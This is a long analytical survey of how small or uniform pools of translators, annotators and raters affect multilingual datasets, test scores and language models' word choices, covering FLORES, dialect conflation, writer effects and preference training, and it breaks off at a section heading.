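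This balances personal style across the methods but doesn't measure it. Each sentence in the main phase has only one from-scratch translation per language, so nobody can compare how two translators would have handled it unaided. Sarti and colleagues used their limited budget for more documents rather than more translators, which made sense for measuring editing speed. Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Translating from scratch into Italian or Ukrainian took about twice as long per word as into Turkish, but with three translators per language, some of that gap could easily come from differences between individual translators.

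One example in the data suggests that editing machine output can also make translations more uniform. The English sentence recommends inland waterways as a good theme for a holiday. The Italian who translated it from scratch called them "un ottimo punto di partenza", an excellent starting point, but the version edited from machine output kept the machine's "un buon tema", a good theme. If every translator in a project edits the same machine draft, adding translators will not remove its influence.

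### Sex, region and period

A demographically uniform pool of translators would produce recognisably uniform text if their backgrounds showed clearly in their work, but the best evidence on sex shows little effect. *Strange bedfellows* (Lynch, 2017), a survey of the field, describes a study by Miriam Shlesinger and colleagues (2010) of 213 literary extracts translated from more than 30 languages. Some features were significantly more common in men's or women's translations, but classifiers that used frequent words to guess a translator's sex did barely better than 50%. The average differences were evidently too small or too inconsistent to identify individuals. Lynch suggests repeating the test with fewer source languages, since having so many could hide a small effect.

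A writer's sex seems to be easier to detect in original writing than in translation. El-Fiqi and colleagues cite a study by Shlomo Argamon and others in which men used more determiners and quantifiers and women used more pronouns. Translators have less room to differ in these ways because the source text determines much of who and what a sentence is about.

Some studies report an effect of the translator's sex, but on very thin evidence. One compared two Persian translations of *Wuthering Heights*, one by a man and one by a woman. With only one translator of each sex, any difference could be purely personal. The same problem affects a study that compared two English versions of a Chinese classic, one by a native speaker of Chinese and the other by a British scholar, and attributed the differences to the translators' social and political settings.

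A translator's region can show at least in spelling. British and American spellings helped to separate Garnett from Pevear and Volokhonsky so well that Hoover removed them, along with proper names and old-fashioned forms such as "to-day", for a total of more than 4,000 words. A publisher may have chosen the spelling, though, and spelling is easy to standardise. The Brazilian results suggest that translators of one era resemble each other, but they don't show whether a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old working today would differ. On this evidence, the individual translator matters more than the demographic group, including sex.

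### One translation per sentence

Most of these differences are hidden when a dataset has one translation per source sentence. Training a translation model raises the probability of each next word in the reference, the human translation it is given, and lowers the probability of the alternatives. If Jonas translated the German sentences about the bread, training pushes the model towards "until" and away from "till", although both are right. If Anna and Jonas split the work, the training data contains both words but never for the same sentence, so it is hard for a researcher to tell, or for the model to learn, whether the choice depends on the source or the translator.

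Scoring has a similar problem. BLEU, a long-standing automatic measure of translation quality, counts how many runs of one to four words a system's output shares with a reference. If a system produces Anna's version and Jonas's is the reference, only 9 of its 14 words, 2 of its 13 word pairs and none of its four-word runs match. Another system that produces Jonas's sentence but mistakenly ends it with "the following week" matches on 16 of 17 words and 15 of 16 pairs. Over a large test set such accidents partly average out, but a system whose usual phrasing happens to match the translator's keeps its advantage. Adding Anna's version as a second reference would give the first system full marks.

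Newer measures may be less sensitive to this. COMET, for example, uses a neural network trained on human quality ratings instead of counting matching words. Scalena and colleagues showed language models 20 passages by a particular translator and asked for more in the same style. In the novels they tested, the style score for the intended translator rose from 0.08 to 0.32 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but the COMET score against that translator's own text rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

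Translating everything twice doubles the cost, or halves the number of source sentences if the budget is fixed. Having two translators both translate a small shared portion is a cheaper way to see the effect of style. In a dataset of 4,000 sentences, sharing 200 would add 5% to the work and show directly where their wording differs.

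## Which speakers, dialects and subjects are left out

When two translators work on the same 200 sentences, their translations show where those two differ, but not how anyone else would have written them. Other people's language drops out of a dataset in stages, as its builders recruit some speakers and miss others, settle on a written standard, pick the texts to translate and have reviewers correct the results. A later stage can undo an earlier one. For example, recruiting a translator who grew up with a rural dialect adds none of that dialect to the data if the guidelines ask for the standard form.

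### Recruitment

FLORES-200, Meta's translation test set, has the same 3,001 sentences in 204 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reports that translators had to be native speakers "educated in the target language" who were highly fluent in English and had at least two years' experience. Where schools teach in another language, few people will meet the education requirement, which excludes those who speak the language every day but never studied in it. The English requirement also excludes many older speakers.

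Volunteer projects leave out different speakers. Vico and Libovický (2026), in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, used social media and word of mouth to collect 145 translations into Piedmontese, an endangered Romance language of northwestern Italy. Few volunteers considered Piedmontese their native language, and most were between 20 and 30, although older people are more likely to speak it.

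Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) signed up 2,997 people from 119 countries to build the *Aya Dataset*, a collection of prompts and answers in 65 languages. More than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35, and 68% were men. Nobody contributed text in the regional Malay dialects that are common in some Malaysian states. The project also kept each language separate, so the data lacks the switching between languages that is normal for many multilingual speakers.

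Some researchers recruit from their own circle. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to false claims in five languages, drew its two native speakers per language from the research team and its personal networks.

### The written standard

Two varieties can share a language code while only one of them appears in the data. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (Ali, Mateus and Mangue, 2026) describes two such cases in Mozambique. About 1.8 million Mozambicans speak Xichangana, which shares a code with South African Tsonga, and 1.2 million speak Nyanja, which shares one with Malawian Chichewa. FLORES had only the South African and Malawian varieties. When Ali and colleagues had the same sentences translated into Xichangana, the letters "sv" occurred 3,681 times, and only 5 times in the Tsonga version, which nearly always has "sw"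 instead.

The translators had to live where people speak the variety, which is a stricter location requirement than most. But they had all trained as linguists in the same university department, so they may share habits.

Most existing Piedmontese data comes from Wikipedia, whose contributors largely follow a standard spelling. Vico and Libovický asked their volunteers to write however felt natural, because only 11% of them thought that people use the standard when they write.

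For four Arabic varieties in FLORES-200, including Tunisian, the translation agencies adapted the Modern Standard Arabic version instead of translating from English. They used lists of equivalent terms to keep the vocabulary consistent. This method probably preserves Tunisian vocabulary better than Tunisian sentence structure.

### Source texts and corrections

All the FLORES sentences come from English-language Wikimedia sites, with a third each from news, children's non-fiction and a travel guide. Ten members of the research lab chose them. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) reports that 1,529 of the 3,001 sentences are about travel. Because translators work from these sentences, recruiting them from more parts of a country would not add subjects such as family arguments or local land disputes.

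Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) built the *BOUQuET* test set to try to fix this. Proficient speakers of seven languages other than English wrote sentences for eight kinds of text, including dialogue and social media comments, and the instructions called for slang and emojis. Translators can work from whichever of these languages they know best, so more people can be recruited. But linguists made up the informal sentences to meet a specification, so these sentences may differ from what people write to their friends.

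A larger annotator pool doesn't broaden a dataset's subjects if the annotators all work from narrow material. For *MGhana-ST*, a speech translation dataset, Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) employed 37 native speakers of Ga, Twi, Ewe and Fante to listen to recordings and translate them into English. The Ga, Twi and Fante recordings came from an earlier collection that leans heavily towards financial technology. The Fante clips average 1.3 seconds, and 38% of the English translations in the Fante test set duplicate another translation.

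Guidelines and reviewers then remove more variation. When researchers translated the FLORES sentences into Emakhuwa, another Mozambican language, they chose its central variety because it was the established standard. According to *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024), they also gave the translators a glossary, which stopped them using loanwords where an Emakhuwa term existed. The translators found the glossary helpful, and it made their work more consistent, but it also means that a loanword most people use at home may never appear in the data.

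FLORES-200's quality reviewers likewise listed "excessive borrowings" among the causes of error. Yet loanwords are one of the main ways neighbouring varieties differ. Malawian Chichewa borrows mostly from English, while Mozambican Nyanja also borrows from Portuguese, so a rule against borrowing can remove evidence of where a speaker lives. Dataset builders make these rules, and recruiting more varied translators would not change the result if they all followed them.

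### How many people wrote the FLORES test sets

Meta's published accounts of the FLORES workflow do not give the number of translators per language. The FLORES-101 paper acknowledges relying on "a small set of translators" for languages with little data, and notes that a rejected translation could go back to the translator who had produced it. For FLORES-200, all the translators for a language began with the same 200 sentences and then agreed with reviewers on spelling and borrowed words. This implies that at least some languages had more than one translator, but also that Meta tried to make them write alike.

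Even these few people did not always write the text themselves. When Meta checked FLORES-101, it found that the most significant problem was copying from online translation engines, although the guidelines forbade it.

Volunteers and researchers now extend the test set under the name FLORES+, and they often report how many people took part. Two people translated and revised the Emakhuwa sentences, and three others evaluated them. Ali and colleagues worked with two experts for each of their three Mozambican languages. *Ibom NLP* (2025), which covers Nigerian minority languages, had three translators per language, but each translated a different part of the data, so one person wrote each test set, apart from the lead translator's corrections. This split does mean that a model trained on one person's sentences is tested on another's.

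*Machine Translation for Nko* (2023) used software that barred translators from copyediting. The project had too few people to keep the two roles separate, so it created extra accounts for its two most experienced translators.

Few people checked the text, either. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) reports that evaluators approved a language for FLORES-101 after scoring a 20% sample. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) used one native speaker per language to recheck the translations in four languages.

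### What builders report about their annotators

Dataset size can hide how small the annotator pool was. Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, produced about 6 million sentences in eight languages by combining translated patterns, nouns and descriptions. For each target language, a junior linguist translated the patterns and descriptions under a senior linguist's supervision.

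Very small pools also make it harder to publish demographic details. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three annotators per country. Its builders described each team as a group because individual profiles could have identified the annotators.

| Dataset | People per language | Who could take part | What the builders report |
|---|---|---|---|
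| FLORES-200, *No Language Left Behind* | No figure | Experienced translators educated in the language and fluent in English | Required qualifications |
| Mozambican additions to FLORES+, Ali and colleagues | 2 | Native speakers living in the area, with professional Portuguese | Training and residence |
| Holistic bias sentences, Tan and colleagues | 2 | One senior and one junior linguist | Roles and required skills |
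| Aya volunteers, Singh and colleagues | Median of 15 | Anyone fluent | Age, gender, country and dialect |
| MGhana-ST, Acquaye and colleagues | 37 across four varieties | Paid native speakers | Native language and employer |
| Piedmontese sentences, Vico and Libovický | Unknown, because volunteers were anonymous | Anyone who understood Piedmontese | Age group, main language and proficiency |
| GENDIS comments, *GENDIS* | 3 per country | Nationals of the country | Age, sex and education, by team |

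Aya has a median of 15 contributors per language, but in 12 of its 65 languages five or fewer people produced all the data, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one contributor each. MGhana-ST's 37 people are a large pool for four small datasets, but they wrote only the English side, so the data contains none of their own Ga or Fante.

Singh and colleagues asked Aya's volunteers for their age and gender, but did not formally ask the paid annotators who corrected machine translations for the project's evaluation set. They nevertheless wrote that they did not believe those annotators' demographics had affected the data. *Aya Model* (2024) uses the same stock paragraph about its human evaluators ("We do not believe that any socio-demographic characteristics have led to any impact"), and *Global MMLU* (2024) repeats it for another paid pool. None of the three versions reports a test of whether demographics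 had an effect.

The belief is more plausible for people correcting a draft than for people writing freely, since a draft leaves fewer choices. But the reason given is that the annotators cared about the project and worked diligently, which affects accuracy more than coverage, because a diligent Parisian still writes Parisian French. Singh and colleagues similarly warn that their volunteers' French data might contain much about France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

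Papers often leave out details about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90% of tasks, but gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% and their training for 19%. These figures are approximate because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details, though it matched a human-checked sample about as well as people matched each other. Dataset builders may also have known details that they didn't report.

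### How much worse models do on missing varieties

Ali and colleagues measured the effect of a missing variety by comparing the same machine translations with two different human translations. They had systems translate 1,012 Portuguese sentences into Tsonga, then scored the results against the existing Tsonga reference and the new Xichangana one using spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which they asked for each variety by name, produced a separate translation for each, as did a version of Meta's NLLB-200 model that they had trained further on both varieties.

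| System | Score for Tsonga | Score for Xichangana |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4 | 7.5 |
| NLLB-200 | 18.9 | 5.8 |
| NLLB-200 with further training | 17.5 | 12.9 |

The gap was smaller for Nyanja, where replacing the Chichewa reference with a Mozambican one lowered the score by 3.0 points for NLLB-200 and 6.1 points for Google.

Ali and colleagues go too far in attributing these differences to the variety alone. The new references also came from different translators, who worked from Portuguese instead of English, and BLEU can fall sharply when one correct translation replaces another as the reference. A second, independent Tsonga translation would show how large that effect is. Changing "sw" to "sv" in the systems' output would show how much of the gap comes from spelling, which a Mozambican reader might easily forgive. As Ali and colleagues acknowledge,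 automatic scores can't determine whether the intended speakers would accept a translation.

The effect of further training is better evidence that the varieties really differ. Training on Xichangana text raised the Xichangana score by 7.0 points and lowered the Tsonga score by 1.4. That text came from religious publications, legal documents and news, so the gain probably reflects more than the two test translators' personal habits.

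A developer with only the Tsonga test set would have seen the loss of 1.4 points but not the gain of 7.0, and would have ranked the best system for Xichangana last. Any test set has this weakness if its writers resemble the people who wrote the training data, because its score estimates how well a system handles those people's language. If half of NLLB-200's users wrote Tsonga and half wrote Xichangana, its average score would be about 12.4, but a Tsonga test set would put it near 18.9, however many sentences the set contained. Reviewers from the same group would not help, since they might mark the other variety's forms as mistakes.

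Models are worse at understanding Piedmontese than Italian, as well as at writing it. Vico and Libovický tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. On one half of the test data, the models' translations into English averaged 61 from Italian and 48 from Piedmontese on chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words. The models sorted Piedmontese sentences by topic nearly as well as Italian ones.

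When the models wrote Piedmontese, their output resembled the volunteers' translations less than the original Italian sentences did. Part of the problem is the measure, because a model that used correct standard spelling would lose points if the volunteer's translation did not. The test was also small, and newer models may do better.

### Annotators or missing text

For many languages, the main obstacle is that hardly any text exists. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that only half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have any written form, and that only a few hundred appear online in a form that computers can process. For languages outside those few hundred, different annotators would not have given models much more to learn from.

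Malay and French have plenty of text, so if a hand-written dataset in either language lacks a dialect, the more likely causes are which contributors signed up and what the builders asked them to write.

Ali and colleagues assembled 43,662 training examples for Xichangana, so usable text existed, but neither Google nor the original NLLB-200 had a separate label for the variety. The systems' weak Xichangana is therefore due partly to how developers sorted the text they had and partly to how little there was. The score was misleadingly high because the only test set under that language code was in the South African variety.

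None of these studies kept the amount of text constant while changing who wrote it, so they can't show what share of the problem is due to the annotators and what share to the scarcity of text.

### When a few fluent speakers are enough

For a language with almost no data, a little text from a few people can bring a large improvement. *Omnilingual MT* reports an experiment with three small, professionally translated datasets in five languages. One of them, MeDLEy, has about 2,200 sentences per language, roughly half as many as the two Faroese translators produced. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on equal amounts of each dataset raised its average score for translation from English from 8.5 to between 18 and 20 on BOUQuET. The gain was similar on FLORES+, so it was not confined to encyclopedic prose.

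The same data made little difference to NLLB-200, which Meta had built for low-resource languages. Its score for translating from English started at 31.8 and ended between 30.6 and 32.5. Sentences from a few translators seem to help most when a model starts with almost no ability in the language. In that case, waiting for a representative pool would harm speakers more than a narrow dataset does.

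Users may prefer a standard variety, especially for school textbooks or medical leaflets read in several regions. A shared spelling makes text easier to search and lets a second person check it. These advantages apply mainly to what a system writes, and people who type in dialect still need the system to understand them.

The case for a standard also depends on whose standard it is. Mozambican Nyanja speakers may want formal prose without wanting it in the Malawian form, and serving them did not take much data in their variety. Ali and colleagues raised NLLB-200's score by 5.3 points using 8,164 training examples in that variety, alongside the data for the other languages.

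## How models pick up the habits of writers and raters

A test set is most likely to overstate a model's ability when the same people wrote both the test and the training data. This is common because dataset builders often collect all their examples from one annotator pool and then split them at random into training and test sets, so most writers end up in both. A model may then score higher by learning how particular people write.

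### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this effect in three English datasets written by crowd workers. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions from scientific facts. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking two everyday concepts. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A few people did a large share of the writing, though it was spread much more evenly in MNLI.

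| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the most productive writer | Share by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17% | 70% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 10% | 22% |

Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on each dataset. They then repeated the training with a code added to every example to identify its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the last gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

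Knowing who wrote a question helps a model only if the writer's habits correlate with the right answers. Suppose one writer tends to make the correct option longer than the wrong ones. A model given the writer's identity can pick the longest option on that writer's questions and ignore length on everyone else's.

In normal use a model gets no such code, so Geva and colleagues tested whether it could identify the writer from the text. They trained BERT to assign each example to one of the five most productive writers or to "other". On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer, but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers. Some of its success may reflect subject matter rather than style, since people can return to favourite topics.

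Next, the team removed all examples by a group of five less productive writers from the training data and tested the model on them. They did this with five groups per dataset and compared each result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower than on the random split for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA it was lower for two groups, by up to 10 points, and on MNLI for three, by up to 5 points.

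The 23-point figure is imprecise because that group wrote about 44 questions, or 0.8% of the dataset. The drop amounts to roughly ten questions, and it varied by about eight points between runs. The fact that all five groups did worse is better evidence than the size of any one drop.

### Hard questions or strange ones

A model could also do badly on new writers because their questions happen to be harder, and writers do seem to differ in this way. When Geva and colleagues held out one very productive writer at a time, accuracy was lower than on a random split in seven of 15 cases and higher in the other eight.

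To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. This should raise accuracy quickly if the model was unused to the writer, but make little difference if the writer's questions were hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed on MNLI, which suggests that writers there differed mostly in how difficult their examples were.

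This is a good control, but it doesn't show what the model had become familiar with. If a writer based several questions on related facts, the model would have learned some useful content from them as well as the writer's style.

Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI fared better because it is much larger and its writers contributed more evenly. Without its most productive writer, MNLI still has more than 360,000 examples by hundreds of people. Three datasets aren't enough to separate the two explanations, since the largest also had the most even contributions. The task may matter too, because writing a single sentence in reply to another leaves less room for habit than writing a question with several answer options.

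Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with large language models. The nearest later result is in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which reports that large models trained to predict individual people's ratings of texts did not generalise well to people missing from the training data. Because that result concerns labels, it leaves open whether a current model would do worse on a new writer's questions. It would be a mistake to apply the 23 points to today's systems, which usually take such tests without first training on thousands of examples by the same writers.

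### One translator for a whole corpus

Writers' habits can also affect how a model uses language. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Jenny Kunz trained small English models from scratch on web text translated from 24 languages, one model per language. Google's Gemma 3 27B produced all the translations, so the study is roughly analogous to a pool of one translator, although many people wrote the original web pages.

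The translated text had a smaller vocabulary. In 100-megabyte samples, text first written in English contained about 836,000 different word forms, while the translated samples contained between 351,000 and 611,000.

Kunz then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Among the models trained on a gigabyte of text, the one trained on original English scored 15.3 on other English web pages, and the 19 trained on translated text scored between 21.0 and 26.0. Part of that gap arises because the test pages came from the same collection as the English model's training pages. The gap was smaller on news text from a different source, where the English model scored 11.8 and the others scored between 13.3 and 15.4.

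The models trained on translated text were also slightly worse at grammar. Kunz gave the models pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and counted how often they assigned the correct one a higher probability. The English model did so about 75% of the time. Among the models trained on a gigabyte of translated text, accuracy ranged from 69.0% for Javanese to 74.4% for Swedish. There was almost no gap when the models were trained on a tenth as much text.

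The single translator's English varied between source languages. Models trained on translations from grammatically similar languages tended to predict each other's training text better, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.25, and subject matter also had an effect. Most models did badly on the text translated from Telugu, apparently because it contained many personal names.

The study didn't train a model on the work of many translators, so it can't show how much of the loss came from using only one. Some of the loss may have come from the traces that translation leaves in text, or from differences in the subjects the web pages covered. Translation errors also mattered, since the better Gemma translated from a language, the better the resulting model predicted English. The study does show that regularities in a large body of training text carry over into a model's predictions. Kunz suggests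 mixing source languages to make such text more varied.

### When a uniform style helps

Uniform writing can also help. Early in post-training, developers often train a model on example answers, a step called fine-tuning. Li, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAR* that when answers were of similar quality, training on those with a more consistent style produced better models.

Li and colleagues began with answers that people had written, either on the programming site Stack Exchange or for a curated general collection called LIMA. A chatbot then rewrote each answer in its own style, keeping the content. It also answered every question from scratch, which made the content more predictable as well. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the programming answers and another on the general ones. The table gives the results when the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

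| Answers used for fine-tuning | Programming problems solved at the first attempt | General answers preferred to GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Human answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 5.7% |

Li and colleagues then built a tool that scores answers for consistency and quality and keeps the best. They used it to pick 2,500 of 320,000 examples, less than 1%. A model fine-tuned on that selection won 4.1% of comparisons with GPT-4, while one fine-tuned on all the examples won 3.9%. With 5,000 examples, the figure was 5.6%.

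A consistent style did not make up for wrong answers. Llama 2 13B, a weaker chatbot, wrote programming answers in a uniform style but made many more mistakes. A model trained on these answers solved 26.4% of problems, no more than when it was trained on the human answers.

These experiments offer only limited support for small pools, because they never compared one human writer with fifty. The consistent text came from a chatbot, and the selection tool learned to pick answers that resembled a chatbot's. Another language model judged the general answers and may have favoured prose similar to its own. The programming results are more convincing because they depend on whether programs pass their tests.

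Still, the finding is compatible with Geva and colleagues' results. A model has to handle questions worded by many different people, but its developer can reasonably want it to answer in one style. Li and colleagues note that variety in the questions matters more for fine-tuning than variety in the answers. A developer could apply both findings by having many people write the questions and giving everyone who writes answers the same style guide. LIMA did something similar with its 1,000 examples, which human experts checked for a consistent style.

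### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Raters' choices can change a model's vocabulary even if the raters write none of its training data. Developers often use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which scores answers by how likely raters are to prefer them. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. Both methods usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

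This process can amplify a preference that raters barely have. In the standard mathematical treatment, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, it follows that

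new odds of A over B = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a plain summary or one with more words like "underscore", and raters choose the second kind 52.4% of the time, which is odds of 1.10 to 1. If β is 1, the trained model also writes the second kind 52.4% of the time. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become 1.10 to the tenth power, or about 2.6 to 1, and the model writes the second kind 72% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 87% of the time.

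Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, and other differences between answers usually matter far more than a few words. But the calculation shows why a model can overuse a word that no rater would have noticed preferring. It also shows that the developer's choice of β determines how strongly the raters' taste affects the model.

### Do raters prefer the overused words?

The figure of 52.4% comes from an experiment by Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared Meta's Llama 3.2 3B before post-training (the base model) and after it (the tuned model). They gave each model the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to continue. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model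 did. Of these, 813 were also significantly more frequent in the tuned model's output than in the human-written second halves of the same abstracts.

The exact ratios are unreliable, because 0.6 per million in a collection of this size is only one or two occurrences. Some entries on the list, such as "radar", came from the subjects of a few abstracts.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. They had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They left out versions containing the best-known of the words, including "delve", because people had begun to associate those words with AI. They recruited 400 participants and excluded almost half, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the remaining 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair, 52.4% favoured the version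 with more of the words.

A simple test that treats every rating as independent gives p < 0.01. But about 210 people judged the same 30 pairs, so the design effect applies here too. Juzek and Ward ran a second analysis that allowed for this and reported an overwhelming result, but their statistic compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The same analysis gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The preference may well be real, but 30 pairs are too few to be confident that it would appear with other abstracts.

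"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word in the tuned model, but raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants as "delve" does. If so, people recruited now can't fully reproduce the choices of raters who worked before anyone was suspicious of such words.

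### Whether the preference belongs to a region

AI companies often recruit raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward did the same. Ninety per cent of their participants were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. They had no comparison group from anywhere else, so the experiment does not show that the preference is specific to these regions.

Juzek and Ward say this themselves and list other possible causes. The participants were young (30 on average), and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. The task itself may be responsible, since people skimming an unfamiliar text could take certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, a more varied pool doing the same hurried work would pass on the same habit.

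*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 201 people recruited in India, which found no significant preference overall. But the experiment was probably too small to detect a preference of 52.4%. Only 607 ratings concerned the relevant pairs, and by the formula from Lee quoted earlier, reliably detecting a preference of that size takes about 4,600 independent judgments.

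*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study by Juzek that compared text by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human news text in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasise". A quirk of one regional English seems unlikely to have caused this directly, but it could have done so indirectly. If most preference data is in English, a model may carry the favoured English words over into other languages.

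### A platform closes in Nigeria

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for a regional influence in the models. The annotation company Scale AI cut off access to its platform Remotasks in Nigeria in March 2024, between Meta's releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi reasoned that Nigerian raters had probably helped to train Llama 2 and probably not Llama 3.1, and compared how post-training changed each model's English.

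Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts, then measured how far their answers were from a sample of US English and from a collection of written Nigerian English. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the frequencies of word pairs in two texts, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts share no word pairs.

| Model | Distance from US English | Distance from Nigerian English | Difference |
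|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

A larger number in the last column means that a model's English is relatively closer to the Nigerian collection. Post-training raised this number by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The difference-in-differences method uses the change in Llama 3.1 as an estimate of what post-training does without Nigerian raters, and subtracts it from the change in Llama 2. The result is 0.0049, which Chooi cautiously attributes to the raters.

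Post-training moved both models away from both US and Nigerian English. Llama 2 is "closer" to Nigerian English only in that it moved away from it less than from US English. The effect is tiny compared with the distance of 0.66 between the two human collections, and Chooi gives no margin of error, so a different set of prompts might have reversed it.

The subtraction removes other influences only if they affected both models equally, which is doubtful. Meta had a year to change its example answers, its instructions to raters and the tone it wanted. The Llama 2 model was also larger, with 13 billion parameters against 8 billion. Even if the raters were responsible, Nigeria might not be the reason, because workers in Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks at the same time.

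Nigerian raters may not have worked on Llama 2. Chooi infers their involvement from Scale AI's many AI company clients and from Meta's purchase of 49% of the firm in 2025.

### Contractions

Chooi also looked for the word pairs that contributed most to the pattern. Those more common in both the Nigerian collection and the tuned Llama 2 included "it is" and "is not", while those more common in both the US sample and the tuned Llama 3.1 included "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this to the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school and some treat contractions as a mistake.

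The explanation is plausible, but the two collections differ in subject matter as well as nationality, as Chooi acknowledges. The other pairs on the lists suggest that subject matter plays a part. The US list includes "I was", "and then" and "trying to", which are typical of stories and personal writing. The Nigerian list includes "such as", "should be" and "can be", which are typical of reports and textbooks. An American textbook would probably have few contractions too.

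Chooi points out that post-training doesn't make every model more formal, since Llama 3.1 became less formal. But Meta may have wanted the later model to sound friendlier. In a survey at a Nigerian college, 87% of students used contractions in writing, so if the raters were mostly young graduates, their own English may not have been especially formal.

### The dispute over "delve"

"Delve" is the best-known example of a word that chatbots overuse. In the biomedical abstracts that Juzek and Ward studied in 2024, "delves" rose from 0.2 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024. That year the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that chatbots might have picked up the word from African annotators, because it is more common in Nigerian English.

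Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which "delve" and similar words were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, so they would include few examples of a rare word, and the check could easily have missed a real difference.

Chooi found the opposite, but on very low counts. The Nigerian collection had 5 word pairs containing "delve" out of about 400,000, and the US sample had 22 out of 7 million, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high. Each use of a word normally belongs to two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the five Nigerian pairs may come from only two or three uses, possibly all by one author.

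The models' answers are also inconclusive. Post-training raised the number of pairs from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. The proportional rise was larger in Llama 2, as expected if Nigerian raters were the cause, but one more pair in the base Llama 2's answers would have made it smaller. The tuned Llama 3.1 used the word more often than the tuned Llama 2, although Llama 3.1 probably had no Nigerian raters. Chooi draws no conclusion from these counts.

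Both studies also count how often people write a word, which is a poor guide to whether they reward it. A rater who never writes "delve" may still find it impressive in someone else's summary. The 2024 experiment in India tested preferences directly, and participants tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. The word was already notorious by then, so the result is weak evidence about raters in 2022. Published evidence neither shows nor rules out that chatbots picked up the word from Nigerian raters.

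### Can four pairs of models show no effect?

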